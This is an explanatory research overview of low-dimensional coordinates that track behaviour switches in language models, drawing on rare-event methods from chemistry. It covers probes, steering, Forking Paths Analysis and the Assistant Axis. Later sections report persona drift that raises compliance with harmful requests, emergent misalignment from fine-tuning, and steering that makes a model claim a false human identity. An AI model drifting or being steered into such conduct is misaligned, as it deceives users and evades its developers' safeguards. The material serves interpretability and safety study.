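# Low-dimensional summaries of neural network internal states that track behaviour switches

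## What a behaviour switch is and what a summary of it should do

A behaviour switch is a change between two defined behaviours of a neural network that is fast compared with the time the network spends in either. For example, a language model may settle on an answer partway through its reasoning, drop its usual persona after a long enough conversation, or become broadly misaligned during fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset). The network's internal state consists of many thousands of numbers, and a summary coordinate is a single number computed from them to track the switch. Many methods for finding such a coordinate come from physics and chemistry, where researchers study rare events such as a molecule changing shape.

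Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured a small and unusually clean case. They asked Qwen3-4B, an open language model with about four billion parameters, whether the sum of four numbers is even. The model had to fill in a template of exactly five lines: two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and finally "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no". At every token (a word or piece of a word) before the verdict, they computed how probable each verdict was as the immediate continuation of the text, and took the difference of the logarithms:

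$$\delta = \log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})$$

A positive $\delta$ favours "yes". A value of 2 means that "yes" has a probability of about 0.88 when only the two verdicts are considered. The answer counted as settled at the first token where $\delta$ favoured the model's eventual verdict by at least 2 and after which $\delta$ never switched to favouring the other verdict. The verdict came 43 tokens into the response on average, and the answer had settled 17 tokens earlier. When the question was whether one sum is larger than another, the answer settled 31 tokens before the verdict.

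Part of the 17-token lead is unsurprising, because any reader can already tell the answer from the fourth line of the template. Also, $\delta$ predicts the answer the model will give, whether or not it is correct. In eight runs of the comparison task, $\delta$ settled on a wrong verdict about 19 tokens before the model wrote it.

Free-form reasoning gives better evidence that the change can be abrupt. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) stopped a model's reasoning after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. In 3,119 pieces of reasoning by gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the largest rise in confidence from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. They excluded cases the model got right without reasoning and cases where reasoning added little confidence, so the figure describes problems on which reasoning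 makes a difference. Not every decision changes in a single step. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), the action a model would take if forced to act immediately changed six times on average before it stabilised, about halfway through the reasoning.

### Activations, directions, probes and steering

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers. Each token position has a vector, meaning a list of numbers, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of work on the internals of neural networks, write the step from one layer to the next as

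$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention adds its output. Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the newest position into probabilities for the next token.

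An activation, $h$, is the vector at a given layer and token position. In Qwen3.5-4B it has 2,560 entries, so the model's 32 layers produce 81,920 numbers for each token of text. An activation can be pictured as a point in a 2,560-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is another vector, $w$. Multiplying the matching entries of $w$ and $h$ and adding up the products, written $w^\top h$, gives a number that measures how far the activation lies along $w$. This projection is the simplest summary coordinate. It works well only if the network represents the property along a fixed direction. Barez and colleagues regard that assumption as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

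A worked example comes from Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. They gave yes/no questions to five models of modest size and recorded the activation at the last token before the reasoning began. They then averaged the activations over the questions that a model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

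The vector $w$ is a contrast direction, the difference between mean activations in two sets of examples. They scored new questions by the angle between the activation and $w$, which makes $w$ a probe, a simple and usually linear model that predicts a quantity from activations. They evaluated the probe by its AUC, the chance that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The AUC was between 0.81 and 1.00 on three of the four tasks. It was between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction, where the models generally gained most from reasoning, as one would expect if the answer forms during the reasoning.

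Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Cox and colleagues replaced the activation $h$ with $h + \alpha w$ at every generated token, where $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the added vector $w$. This often flipped the model's final answer.

### The clocks along which a switch can occur

"Before" and "after" need an ordering. There are three natural clocks for a behaviour switch, and some methods treat layer depth as a fourth.

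| Ordering | What changes at each step | What stays fixed | Where chance enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated | The response grows by one token | Weights and prompt | Sampling of each token |
| Amount of context | The text before the response grows | Weights | Choice of text; sampling of the response |
| Training steps | The weights | Architecture and test questions | Starting weights; order of the data |
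| Layer depth | The activation passes to the next layer | Weights and text | Nowhere |

The parity verdict belongs to the first clock, the loss of a persona to the second, and misalignment from fine-tuning to the third. On the context clock, the text of a real conversation grows turn by turn, and one run passes through the switch. In many experiments, researchers instead compare responses to separate prompts of different lengths, so no single run passes through the switch.

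A method that assumes the internal state always changes by the same rule suits token generation better than layer depth, because generating tokens applies the same network repeatedly, whereas a model has only a few dozen layers, each with its own weights. Changes across layers can still look much like changes over time. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), the probability of the answer is close to chance in the early layers, rises through the middle of the network and often jumps near the end. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, count depth, context length, training and inference among the possible orderings and do not expect any one of them to be canonical.

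### Why a few coordinates might be enough

The hope of tracking a complicated system with one or two numbers comes from the study of molecules. Alanine dipeptide has 22 atoms, so describing their positions takes 66 coordinates. *Leveraging Transformer Models to Capture Multi-Scale Dynamics in Biomolecules by Nano-GPT* simulates it with 888 water molecules, which brings the total to about 8,000 coordinates. But according to *Building multiscale Markov state models by systematic mapping of temporal communities*, the molecule moves largely along two angles, $\phi$ and $\psi$, which measure how far its backbone has twisted around particular bonds. Most of the other coordinates jitter quickly around values that depend on these slower angles, and the jitter averages out during the long waits between changes of shape.

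No law guarantees that a few variables are enough to predict a neural network's behaviour, but several groups want to find out whether they are. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Learning Theory* includes the questions of what the "relevant coarse-grained variables" of training are and whether equations for a few of them could predict how a training run turns out. The institute hopes that such variables would make it possible to intervene before a model develops harmful tendencies. Greenspan and colleagues want a stricter result that sets limits on how much the discarded detail could matter.

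### Telling states apart and measuring progress

An order parameter distinguishes regimes by taking different typical values in each. A reaction coordinate also measures how far the system has progressed from one state to another. Mori, Okazaki and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Deep learning of committor and explainable artificial intelligence analysis* and apply it to table salt in water.

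In simulations of one sodium ion and one chloride ion, the pair counts as bound when the ions are less than 3.2 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and as separated when they are more than 4.3 ångströms apart, with an energy barrier at 3.6. Distance distinguishes the two states, so it is a good order parameter. If it were also a good reaction coordinate, restarting the simulation many times from any arrangement at the barrier, with fresh random velocities, would end in separation about half the time.

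In the simulations that *What Rate Theories Compute* (2026) reviews, some arrangements at the barrier distance nearly always returned to contact, while others nearly always separated. The outcome depended on the position of the surrounding water molecules, which the distance between the ions does not include. An average over all the arrangements could still be near one half, so researchers can detect the distance's failure as a summary only by testing each arrangement separately. This test measures the committor, which is the probability that an arrangement reaches one state before the other.

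The two standard angles of alanine dipeptide, $\phi$ and $\psi$, have the same defect. Bolhuis, Dellago and Chandler (2000), in *Reaction coordinates of biomolecular isomerization*, found that these angles separate the molecule's shapes but are not enough to describe the transition between them. Even in a vacuum, a third angle matters. For configurations near the barrier on a map of $\phi$ and $\psi$, the probability of reaching the new shape was spread almost evenly from 0 to 1, and it clustered around one half only when the third angle was included.

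For language models, *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) makes a closely parallel distinction between the probability that a model's answer would be correct if it had to stop now and the probability that its final answer will be correct. The two are equal when the reasoning ends but can differ at any point before. Two partial responses with the same current answer may have quite different likely outcomes, as may two ion pairs at the same distance. Zhang and colleagues' $\delta$ is a "stop now" quantity because it scores a verdict written immediately, skipping the remaining lines of the template.

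An order parameter is enough for some purposes. Forward flux sampling, a method for simulating rare events, needs only a quantity that increases as the system moves from one state to the other. But *Forward Flux Sampling for rare event simulations* (2009) warns that a poor choice of order parameter wastes computation and can give wrong results when the number of sampled paths is small.

### The Markov property

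A description of a system is Markov if also knowing the system's past would not improve predictions of its future. A chess position is nearly Markov because, apart from the rules on castling, en passant and repetition, the legal continuations do not depend on how the pieces got there.

For a language model with fixed weights and sampling settings, the complete text so far determines the probabilities of everything that follows, so the text is Markov. A single activation may not be, because attention at later tokens also reads from earlier positions, and two texts that produce the same activation at one layer and position can continue differently. Reducing that activation to one number discards still more information. Chemists have the same concern when they describe a molecule by a few angles. *Thermodynamic and Kinetic Analysis of Molecular Conformational Dynamics in a Riemannian Framework*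 treats alanine dipeptide as a case where motion followed through a few coordinates may not be strictly Markov. Many methods assume the Markov property, including those that search for slow modes, the functions of the state whose values persist longest.

### Three demands on a summary

Researchers want a summary coordinate to predict which behaviour will follow, have a meaning a person can understand, and change the behaviour when moved. A coordinate can meet one of these criteria and fail another.

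The parity experiment is an example of prediction without control. A linear probe on the activations of layer 21 recovered $\delta$ with a correlation of about 0.95, and $\delta$ has a plain meaning. But when Zhang and colleagues steered the model along directions fitted to predict $\delta$, even the strongest push moved $\delta$ the intended way in only 68% of cases. The average shift was 0.12, while $\delta$ was typically 2.58 from the point where the preferred verdict changes, and no written verdict flipped. Prediction also got worse when they applied a probe to a reworded template that was not in its training data, with the correlation falling to between 0.38 and 0.44.

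Directions that predict a behaviour vary widely in how much control they give over it. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict from activations, sometimes before any reasoning, whether a model would call an external tool. Steering along the direction they found flipped 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark.

A flip alone is weak evidence of control. Cox and colleagues also pushed activations in random directions, at right angles to the contrast direction and of the same length. With strong pushes, the flip rate rose towards 50%, as you would expect from a damaged model guessing between two options. Their evidence for control is that the contrast directions still caused more flips than the random ones, by the widest margin in the larger models.

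A summary can also be hard to interpret. Mori and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether an ion pair would separate from 1,296 descriptors of the surrounding water. The network's output followed the measured chances of separation overall, but cases with an output at the midpoint had measured chances anywhere from 0 to 1. They couldn't read the mechanism directly from the network, and needed a separate analysis of how much each descriptor contributed, which pointed to the oxygen atoms around the sodium ion.

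It is more troublesome when a coordinate doesn't measure what it appears to measure. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) studied a synthetic reasoning task in which Qwen3.5-4B weighs several candidates. They took activations from just before the model named a wrong candidate and trained one probe to recover that candidate and another to recover the model's final answer. The first probe was right 96.6% of the time, and the second was right 22.1% of the time, where chance is 18.6%. A probe that does well just before a model states its answer may therefore be detecting the next word rather than a decision. The pattern reversed for Qwen3-8B on exam questions, where the final answer was much easier to decode than the next candidate. The two experiments differed in model, task, token positions and type of probe, and Han and colleagues could not determine which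 difference was responsible.

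## Defining the two behaviours and finding when the switch happens

To test a summary coordinate, researchers need a record of which behaviour each run ended in and where in the run that outcome became likely. They can make this record from the model's outputs alone, before looking at any activations. If they define the behaviours badly, the record will include false switches or miss real ones.

### Labelling every run

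The standard way to define two states in the study of rare events in molecules needs only an order parameter, $\lambda$. In *Elaborating Transition Interface Sampling Methods*, a system is in state A when $\lambda$ is below a value $\lambda_A$, in state B when it is above a higher value $\lambda_B$, and in neither state between the two.

For a language model, A and B are usually kinds of finished response, such as "answers yes" and "answers no". If the response has a fixed format, a short program called a parser can extract the label. Free-form text usually needs a judge, a second model that assigns the label, as when researchers score misalignment during fine-tuning. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues used both methods, extracting the final answer with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and tidying it with a few lines of code. A judge's errors are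 most harmful when they depend on the style of the response. For example, if a judge mistakes blunt answers for refusals, a model that has only become blunter will appear to have switched to refusing.

Some continuations never finish, so researchers also need a token limit and a label for those that reach it. In a follow-up, *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) stopped continuations after 400 tokens for one model and 1,536 for another, and labelled each one A, B, C, D or Other. At one of the abrupt changes they found, continuations stopped reaching any answer rather than switching to a different one.

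An invented example shows how much the treatment of unfinished runs can matter. Suppose researchers sample 100 continuations from each of two neighbouring positions in a response:

| Outcome | Position 40 | Position 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Ends with "yes" | 50 | 25 |
| Ends with "no" | 50 | 25 |
| No answer within the limit | 0 | 50 |

B's share rises from 50% to 75% if B means "does not end with yes", falls to 25% if it means "ends with no", and stays at 50% if the researchers discard unfinished runs. Discarding them is risky because runs that take longer may be harder and might have ended differently. Reporting all three shares is safer.

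Labels that are too broad can also hide a switch. On one arithmetic problem in the 2024 experiments, the model's most likely final answer was $3,528 if it wrote an opening parenthesis at a certain point and $504 if it wrote "by". Both answers were wrong (the correct answer was 21), so researchers who labelled responses only as right or wrong would have seen no change.

Similarly, a score of zero can mean that a model does not know the answer or that it did not give one in the required form. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) retrained a small language model 80 times from different random starting points, on data that included questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. With 10% MMLU data, one group of models scored near 0% because they had failed to learn the answer format, while another scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing.

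Finally, B should be a behaviour that lasts. *A Novel Path Sampling Method for the Calculation of Rate Constants* describes simulated pairs of atoms that counted as being in state B once they were far enough apart. Some pairs crossed the boundary and came straight back, which violated the method's assumption that B is stable. Adding the speed of separation to the definition of B solved the problem. Similarly, a language model that writes "No. Wait, actually yes" enters B and immediately leaves it if its first stated answer counts as B. Using the final answer avoids this, as does requiring the new behaviour to persist for several sentences or turns.

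### Forking Paths Analysis

Labels on finished runs don't reveal when the outcome became likely. Forking Paths Analysis, the method of the 2024 paper, estimates this by restarting the model from every position in a response:

1. Generate one response, always taking the most probable next token. This is the base path, $x^*$.
2. At each position $t$, keep the text before $t$ and list the tokens that could plausibly come next. Bigelow and colleagues took up to ten, each with a probability of at least 5%.
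3. Put each of these tokens, $w$, at position $t$ and sample $S$ continuations to the end. They used $S = 30$.
4. Extract the final answer from each continuation.
5. Average the results, weighting each token by its probability.

This gives an outcome distribution for every position:

$$o_t(k) = \sum_w p(w \mid x^*_{<t})\, q_{t,w}(k)$$

Here $q_{t,w}(k)$ is the share of continuations after token $w$ that end in answer $k$. If a token with probability 0.7 leads to answer A 90% of the time, and one with probability 0.3 leads to it 20% of the time, then A's share at that position is $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.69$. (The 2024 formula also weights each continuation by its own probability. A plain average does this implicitly, since likely continuations turn up more often.)

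The next step is to look for abrupt changes in $o_t$. Bigelow and colleagues first reduced it to one number per position, its distance from the distribution at the start:

$$y_t = \lVert o_t - o_0 \rVert_2$$

They then fitted a Bayesian change-point model, which divides the series into segments, fits a straight line to each, and estimates the probability of a break at each position. They counted a response as having a change point if at least one break was more than nine times as probable as no break.

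Reducing the distribution to a distance can miss a switch. If a model starts evenly split between three answers, certainty in the first answer and certainty in the second are both 0.82 from the start, so a sudden switch between them would leave $y_t$ unchanged.

The experiments used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on about 30 questions for each of seven tasks.

| Task | What the model does | Responses with a change point | Mean survival |
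|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Tracks a coin through flips | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter | Joins the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA | Multiple-choice algebra | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8k | Arithmetic word problems | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that combine several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze | Writes a story with one of two endings | 7% | 0.27 |

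With so few questions, 30% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, so the order of the entries in the middle of the table is uncertain. The detector also tended to find false breaks in nearly flat series. Bigelow and colleagues compensated for this by adding a little noise and tuning a setting by hand, which makes the exact percentages even less certain.

The most informative change points come well before the answer. In one HotpotQA question, the model had to identify an actress from her date of birth. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until token 34, where the model wrote "Mia". After that, nearly all continuations ended with Mia Sara. In many LastLetter responses, by contrast, the outcome stayed uncertain until the model wrote the answer.

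The survival column comes from a separate analysis of tokens that the model could have written but didn't. The hazard $h(t)$ is the total probability, at position $t$, of alternative tokens whose outcome distribution is more than 0.6 from that of the token on the base path. For comparison, going from a 50–50 split to 85–15 is a distance of about 0.5. The chance of reaching the end without taking such a token is

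$$S(T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \bigl(1 - h(t)\bigr)$$

The paper gives the formula as $1 - \prod h(t)$, but only the standard form above produces the falling curves it describes. Small hazards add up, so a 1% hazard at each of 200 tokens leaves a 13% chance of survival. Survival had almost no correlation with the number of change points. CoinFlip is the oddest case, with no change points and a mean survival of only 0.20.

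Bigelow and colleagues call a token a forking token if replacing it leads to a very different outcome. Other researchers use the term for any position where the model is very unsure of the next token. According to *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025), the choices at those positions often don't affect the outcome, such as "company" or "company's", and sampling continuations is a more reliable way to find forking tokens. The GPT-3.5 results also suggest that next-token probabilities are a poor substitute for sampling, since they barely correlated with the probability of a change point.

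### The cost, and how many samples a jump requires

Analysing a single response took about a million tokens, or roughly $2 at GPT-3.5's prices. The 2026 follow-up used 1.77 billion tokens to test two eight-billion-parameter models on 100 questions, or nearly nine million tokens per response. Predicting the outcome distribution from activations could avoid much of this computation.

Sampling fewer continuations saves money but adds noise. The standard error of a share $p$ estimated from $S$ continuations is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/S}$. With 30 continuations and an even split, this is about 9 percentage points. The difference between two neighbouring positions then has a standard error of about 13 points, so a jump of that size could easily be noise. With 1,000 continuations, the standard error of the difference falls to about 2 points.

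In 2026, Bigelow and colleagues tested whether sampling noise makes these curves jagged. They split 1,000 continuations per position into separate groups and compared the groups' estimates. The disagreement shrank almost exactly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{S}$, where $S$ is the number of samples, as expected if sampling alone caused it. As they added samples, the curves became smooth nearly everywhere, but a few forks remained sharp.

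This regularity allowed them to get more from small samples. They located the breaks with an algorithm called PELT, which chooses the division into segments that minimises

$$\sum_{i} C(\text{segment } i) + \kappa m$$

where $C$ measures how badly a constant distribution fits the answer counts in a segment, $m$ is the number of breaks and $\kappa$ is a penalty for each one. This works on the counts for all answers together, so it avoids the blind spot of $y_t$. They then averaged neighbouring positions within each segment, never across a break. With measurements at every fourth token, five continuations per position were as accurate after smoothing as about 25 without it.

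The saving is smaller at the largest forks, which matter most, and smoothing was slightly worse there than using the raw data. Wide spacing also misses forks. With 30 continuations, the error near forks rose from 0.067 when sampling every fourth token to 0.159 when sampling every sixteenth. The Python library they used, ruptures, substitutes a different $C$ without warning if a custom one doesn't inherit from the library's own class.

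### Artefacts that imitate or hide a jump

More samples do not help if the choice of measure creates the jump. Suppose the log-odds of B against A, $\delta$, rise steadily from −6 to 6 over 120 tokens. The probability of B, $1/(1 + e^{-\delta})$, rises from 0.2% to 12% in the first 40 tokens, to 88% in the next 40, and to 99.8% in the last 40. The curve looks like a switch, although $\delta$ grew by 0.1 at every token. Going from 10% to 90% takes 44 tokens, with 38 on either side, so the change is not fast compared with the time spent in either behaviour.

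If $\delta$ instead rose at the same rate from −30 to 30 over 600 tokens, the model would spend 278 tokens on either side of the same 44-token change. This would be a genuine behaviour switch even though $\delta$ never changed abruptly. Plotting both $\delta$ and the probability helps separate whether the behaviour switched from whether $\delta$ changed abruptly, but rollouts give poor estimates of extreme log-odds. If B has a true chance of 1%, 30 rollouts will contain no B 74% of the time, so slow growth in $\delta$ can be missed.

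Thresholds exaggerate change further. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a pass mark $\tau$ turns a continuous score $Z_s$ at scale $s$ into $A_s = \mathbb{P}\{Z_s > \tau\}$, which can change sharply while $Z_s$ changes smoothly. On a two-choice question, raising the probability of the correct answer from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the grade from 0 to 1. This jump is only an artefact if the model samples its answers, because its behaviour has barely changed. If the model always takes the most probable token, its answer really has flipped.

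Counting an answer as correct only if every token is right has a similar effect. If each token is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, an answer of $L$ tokens is correct with probability $p^L$. For ten tokens, this is 0.1% when $p$ is 0.5, 3% when it is 0.7, 35% when it is 0.9 and 90% when it is 0.99. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) used this argument to explain abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models. More than 92% of the claimed cases in one large benchmark came from two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, it improved smoothly with model size.

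Some jumps remain when researchers replace accuracy with another metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced accuracy on two exam benchmarks with the probability of the correct answer and with a squared-error score. Both still began to improve only after the training loss fell below a certain level. Zhao and colleagues found two separate groups in the experiments with 80 retrained models, even when they measured loss instead of accuracy.

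Averaging across learners has the opposite effect and can make abrupt changes look gradual. In a psychology paper, *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, Smith and Ell (2015) simulated 50 learners who each jumped from about 50% to nearly 100% correct. The jumps came at different times, on average at block 50 of 100 with a standard deviation of 32 blocks. With those settings, the expected average score is about 59% at block 20, 75% at block 50 and 91% at block 80. It never rises by more than about 0.6 percentage points per block, although each learner jumped by about 50.

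The same thing happens in the training of language models. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed the loss on individual tokens of text and found that it typically stayed level, dropped over a short interval and levelled off again. The drops came at very different times, so the average loss declined smoothly. To date such a change in a single curve $f$, *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) takes the time $t$ that maximises

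$$[f(t+\Delta) - f(t)] - [f(t) - f(t-\Delta)]$$

This is the point where the curve accelerates most over steps of length $\Delta$.

Smith and Ell recovered the jump by aligning the learners at the moment each one reached a criterion before averaging their results. Alignment can also create an artificial jump. Their criterion was at least five correct answers out of six, so the block just before it had four or fewer. A learner with a constant accuracy of 75% would average 59% in that block and 89% in the blocks that met the criterion. Smith and Ell showed by simulation that this bias was negligible for their human learners, whose accuracy rose from 55% to 96%. With language models, researchers can avoid the bias by using half of the rollouts to locate the switch and the other half to measure its size.

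### Internal and behavioural changes can come at different times

A network can change internally before its behaviour switches, so even a good measurement of the switch does not show when the internal change happened. Barez and colleagues give the example of grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and then, much later and quite suddenly, begins to answer new ones correctly. In networks trained on modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock), the mechanism for the general solution grew gradually during the long plateau before test accuracy jumped. Researchers identified that mechanism in the finished network and then traced it back through earlier checkpoints, which is easier than predicting the jump.

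The text can also lag behind the activations within a single response. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared probes on the activations of two large reasoning models with a monitor that read only the text. The probes could identify the final answer far earlier than the monitor, especially on easy recall questions. Han and colleagues' experiments show that a model has not necessarily settled on an answer when a probe can decode it, so the time at which a probe first succeeds and the time at which rollouts change their outcome need separate measurements.

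## Starting with one direction in activation space

The cheapest summary coordinate is the projection onto a contrast direction, which needs only two sets of labelled examples and a subtraction. For behaviours A and B, the direction is

$$w = \mu_B - \mu_A$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the mean activations at a chosen layer and token. The projection comes in arbitrary units, so it helps to rescale it. For an example $x$ with activation $h(x)$, the rescaled coordinate is

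$$s(x) = \frac{w^\top \bigl(h(x) - \mu_A\bigr)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

This coordinate is 0 at the average A activation and 1 at the average B activation. It is calculated only from finished examples of each behaviour, with no information about how activations change during a switch, so a value of 0.5 does not necessarily mean that the network is halfway through one.

### Choosing the examples, the layer and the token

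The subtraction keeps everything that differs on average between the two sets, including differences unrelated to the behaviour. If the A examples are about programming and the B examples are about poetry, $w$ will partly measure the topic. Using pairs of examples that share a question and differ only in the answer avoids this. Similarly, if every B example ends with "Yes", $w$ will partly measure that word. Writing the questions so that "Yes" is the B answer to half of them and the A answer to the rest avoids this problem.

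The middle of the network is a reasonable first guess for which layer to use. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) compared how well a contrast direction steered Llama-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, at different layers. The effect grew towards the middle layers, was strongest around layer 13 of 32, and then declined. The best layer for steering may not be the best for prediction. The best of 32 layers will also look good partly by luck, so researchers should choose the layer on one set of examples and report results on another.

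The choice of token determines when the coordinate is available. An activation from the last token of the prompt is available before the model writes anything. An average over all the tokens of a response is less sensitive to wording, but researchers can compute it only after the response is finished, so they can't use it to predict how that response will end.

### How it differs from a principal component and a probe

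Two other methods also produce a single direction. The first principal component is the direction along which activations vary most, and finding it requires no labels. A logistic probe uses the labels to fit

$$p(B \mid h) = \sigma(u^\top h + c), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

and its direction, $u$, is the one that best predicts them.

An invented example with two-entry activations shows how far apart the three can be. Suppose B activations are higher than A activations by 2 in the first entry and by 1 in the second. Within each behaviour, the first entry is noisy, with a standard deviation of 4, and the second is steady, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the noise is normal and independent, the directions are as follows:

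| Method | Relative weight on the two entries | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast direction | 2 : 1 | 0.67 |
| First principal component | 1 : 0.03 | 0.64 |
| Logistic probe, with ample data | 0.03 : 1 | 0.93 |

The principal component mostly captures the noise. The probe gives almost no weight to the noisy first entry and separates the behaviours far better. But typical A and B activations differ most in that entry, so moving an activation along the probe's direction would not turn a typical A activation into a typical B one.

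The contrast direction is better suited to that job. Im and Li prove that among all fixed vectors $v$, the mean difference minimises the average squared error

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_B - h_A - v \rVert^2$$

over pairs of activations. This follows from the fact that an average minimises squared error, and it concerns activations rather than behaviour. Their experiments support it for behaviour too. They steered Llama-7B-Chat towards seven behaviours, and the contrast direction gave the highest accuracy on multiple-choice questions for all seven. For refusal, it reached 90%, compared with 80% for the probe and about 65% for two methods based on principal components. When GPT-4 scored written answers instead, the contrast direction had the largest effect for four behaviours and the probe for the other three.

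The same vector often made the target answer less likely when the model already favoured it. On such questions about corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), steering lowered the average probability of that answer by 44 percentage points. The vector is the shift from typical A activations to typical B ones, so adding it to a B activation can produce an activation typical of neither.

Contrast and probe directions are often nearly the same. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The average across layers was 0.98 or 0.99 for compassion, depending on the model. It was 0.80 for honesty in a Qwen model, where the two sets of activations overlapped more. A probe can separate activations cleanly even where steering is unreliable.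 In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), activations from the less steerable datasets could overlap along the contrast direction but not along a direction fitted to separate them.

### The Assistant Axis

The most extensive use of a contrast direction to follow a persona is by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*. They studied three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and first built a vector for each of many roles:

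1. List 275 roles, such as reviewer, bard and ghost, and write five system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) for each.
2. Ask the model the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gives 1,200 responses per role.
3. Have a second model judge whether each response plays the role fully, plays it partly while still identifying as an AI, or doesn't play it.
4. Average the middle-layer residual stream over all tokens of the full responses, and separately over those of the partial ones, leaving out any group with fewer than ten responses.

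This produced between 377 and 463 role vectors per model. They repeated the procedure with 240 character traits, such as "methodical" and "flippant".

The role vectors varied along fairly few directions. Four principal components accounted for 70% of the variance in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. In each model, the first component ran from fantastical characters to professional ones such as consultants and reviewers. The model's default persona lay 3% of the component's range from the professional end. On the other leading components, it lay between 27% and 50% of the range from the nearer end. The first component of the trait vectors was similar, with "calm" and "methodical" at one end and "bitter" and "flippant" at the other.

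Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as a contrast direction:

$$w = \mu_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \mu_r$$

where $\mu_{\text{default}}$ is the average activation when the model answers as itself, and $\mu_r$ is the vector for the $r$-th of $R$ fully played roles. A higher projection means a more Assistant-like response. At the middle layer, the axis had a cosine similarity of more than 0.71 with the first principal component in every model.

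They recommend the contrast direction over the first component because the component's meaning depends on how a particular model's roles vary. In Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of one of the main models, the default persona did not lie at either end of the first component, and steering along it gave ambiguous results. The contrast direction separates the default persona from the average role by construction.

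#### How conversations move along it

Fine-tuning can shift a model's persona during training. Lu and colleagues tested whether ordinary conversations can shift it too, using other language models to play the user. They ran 100 conversations per topic, each up to 15 turns long. The tested models stayed near the Assistant end in conversations about coding and, for the most part, writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened in all three tested models and with each of the three simulated users.

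The published curves are averages over conversations, so a gradual decline could consist of abrupt drops at different turns, as with Smith and Ell's learners. Movement along the axis also does not simply accumulate from turn to turn. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in where the next response fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variance in how far it had moved since the previous response. In one conversation, a role-play prompt moved Qwen far from the Assistant end on the first turn, and ordinary how-to questions later brought it back.

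The coordinate partly predicted behaviour. Lu and colleagues generated 2,750 opening turns in different roles and followed each with 440 harmful requests. The further the first response was from the Assistant end, the more often the model complied on the second turn, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. It very rarely gave a harmful response when the first one was near the Assistant end. At greater distances, compliance also depended on the role, so distance alone does not determine behaviour. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the Assistant end, but the model complied more often as a demon.

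Coding conversations may be less stable than these results imply. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of long coding sessions in which models act as agents, measured persona changes through behaviour and found substantial drift in some of 23 frontier models from ten organisations. The sessions were much longer than 15 turns, but the models continued transcripts they had not produced, so the results don't establish how far a model drifts in its own sessions.

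#### What happened when researchers moved it

Steering away from the Assistant end made all three models more likely to take on the identity of the character in their prompt. Before steering, Qwen, prompted to play an economist, answered that Alibaba had developed it when asked where it came from. After steering, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering pushed Llama and Gemma into mystical, theatrical prose that the prompt had not asked for.

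Steering in the other direction reduced harmful responses to prompts that assign a harmful persona. Lu and colleagues also tried a gentler intervention, activation capping, which acts only when the projection falls too low:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(v^\top h - \tau,\ 0)$$

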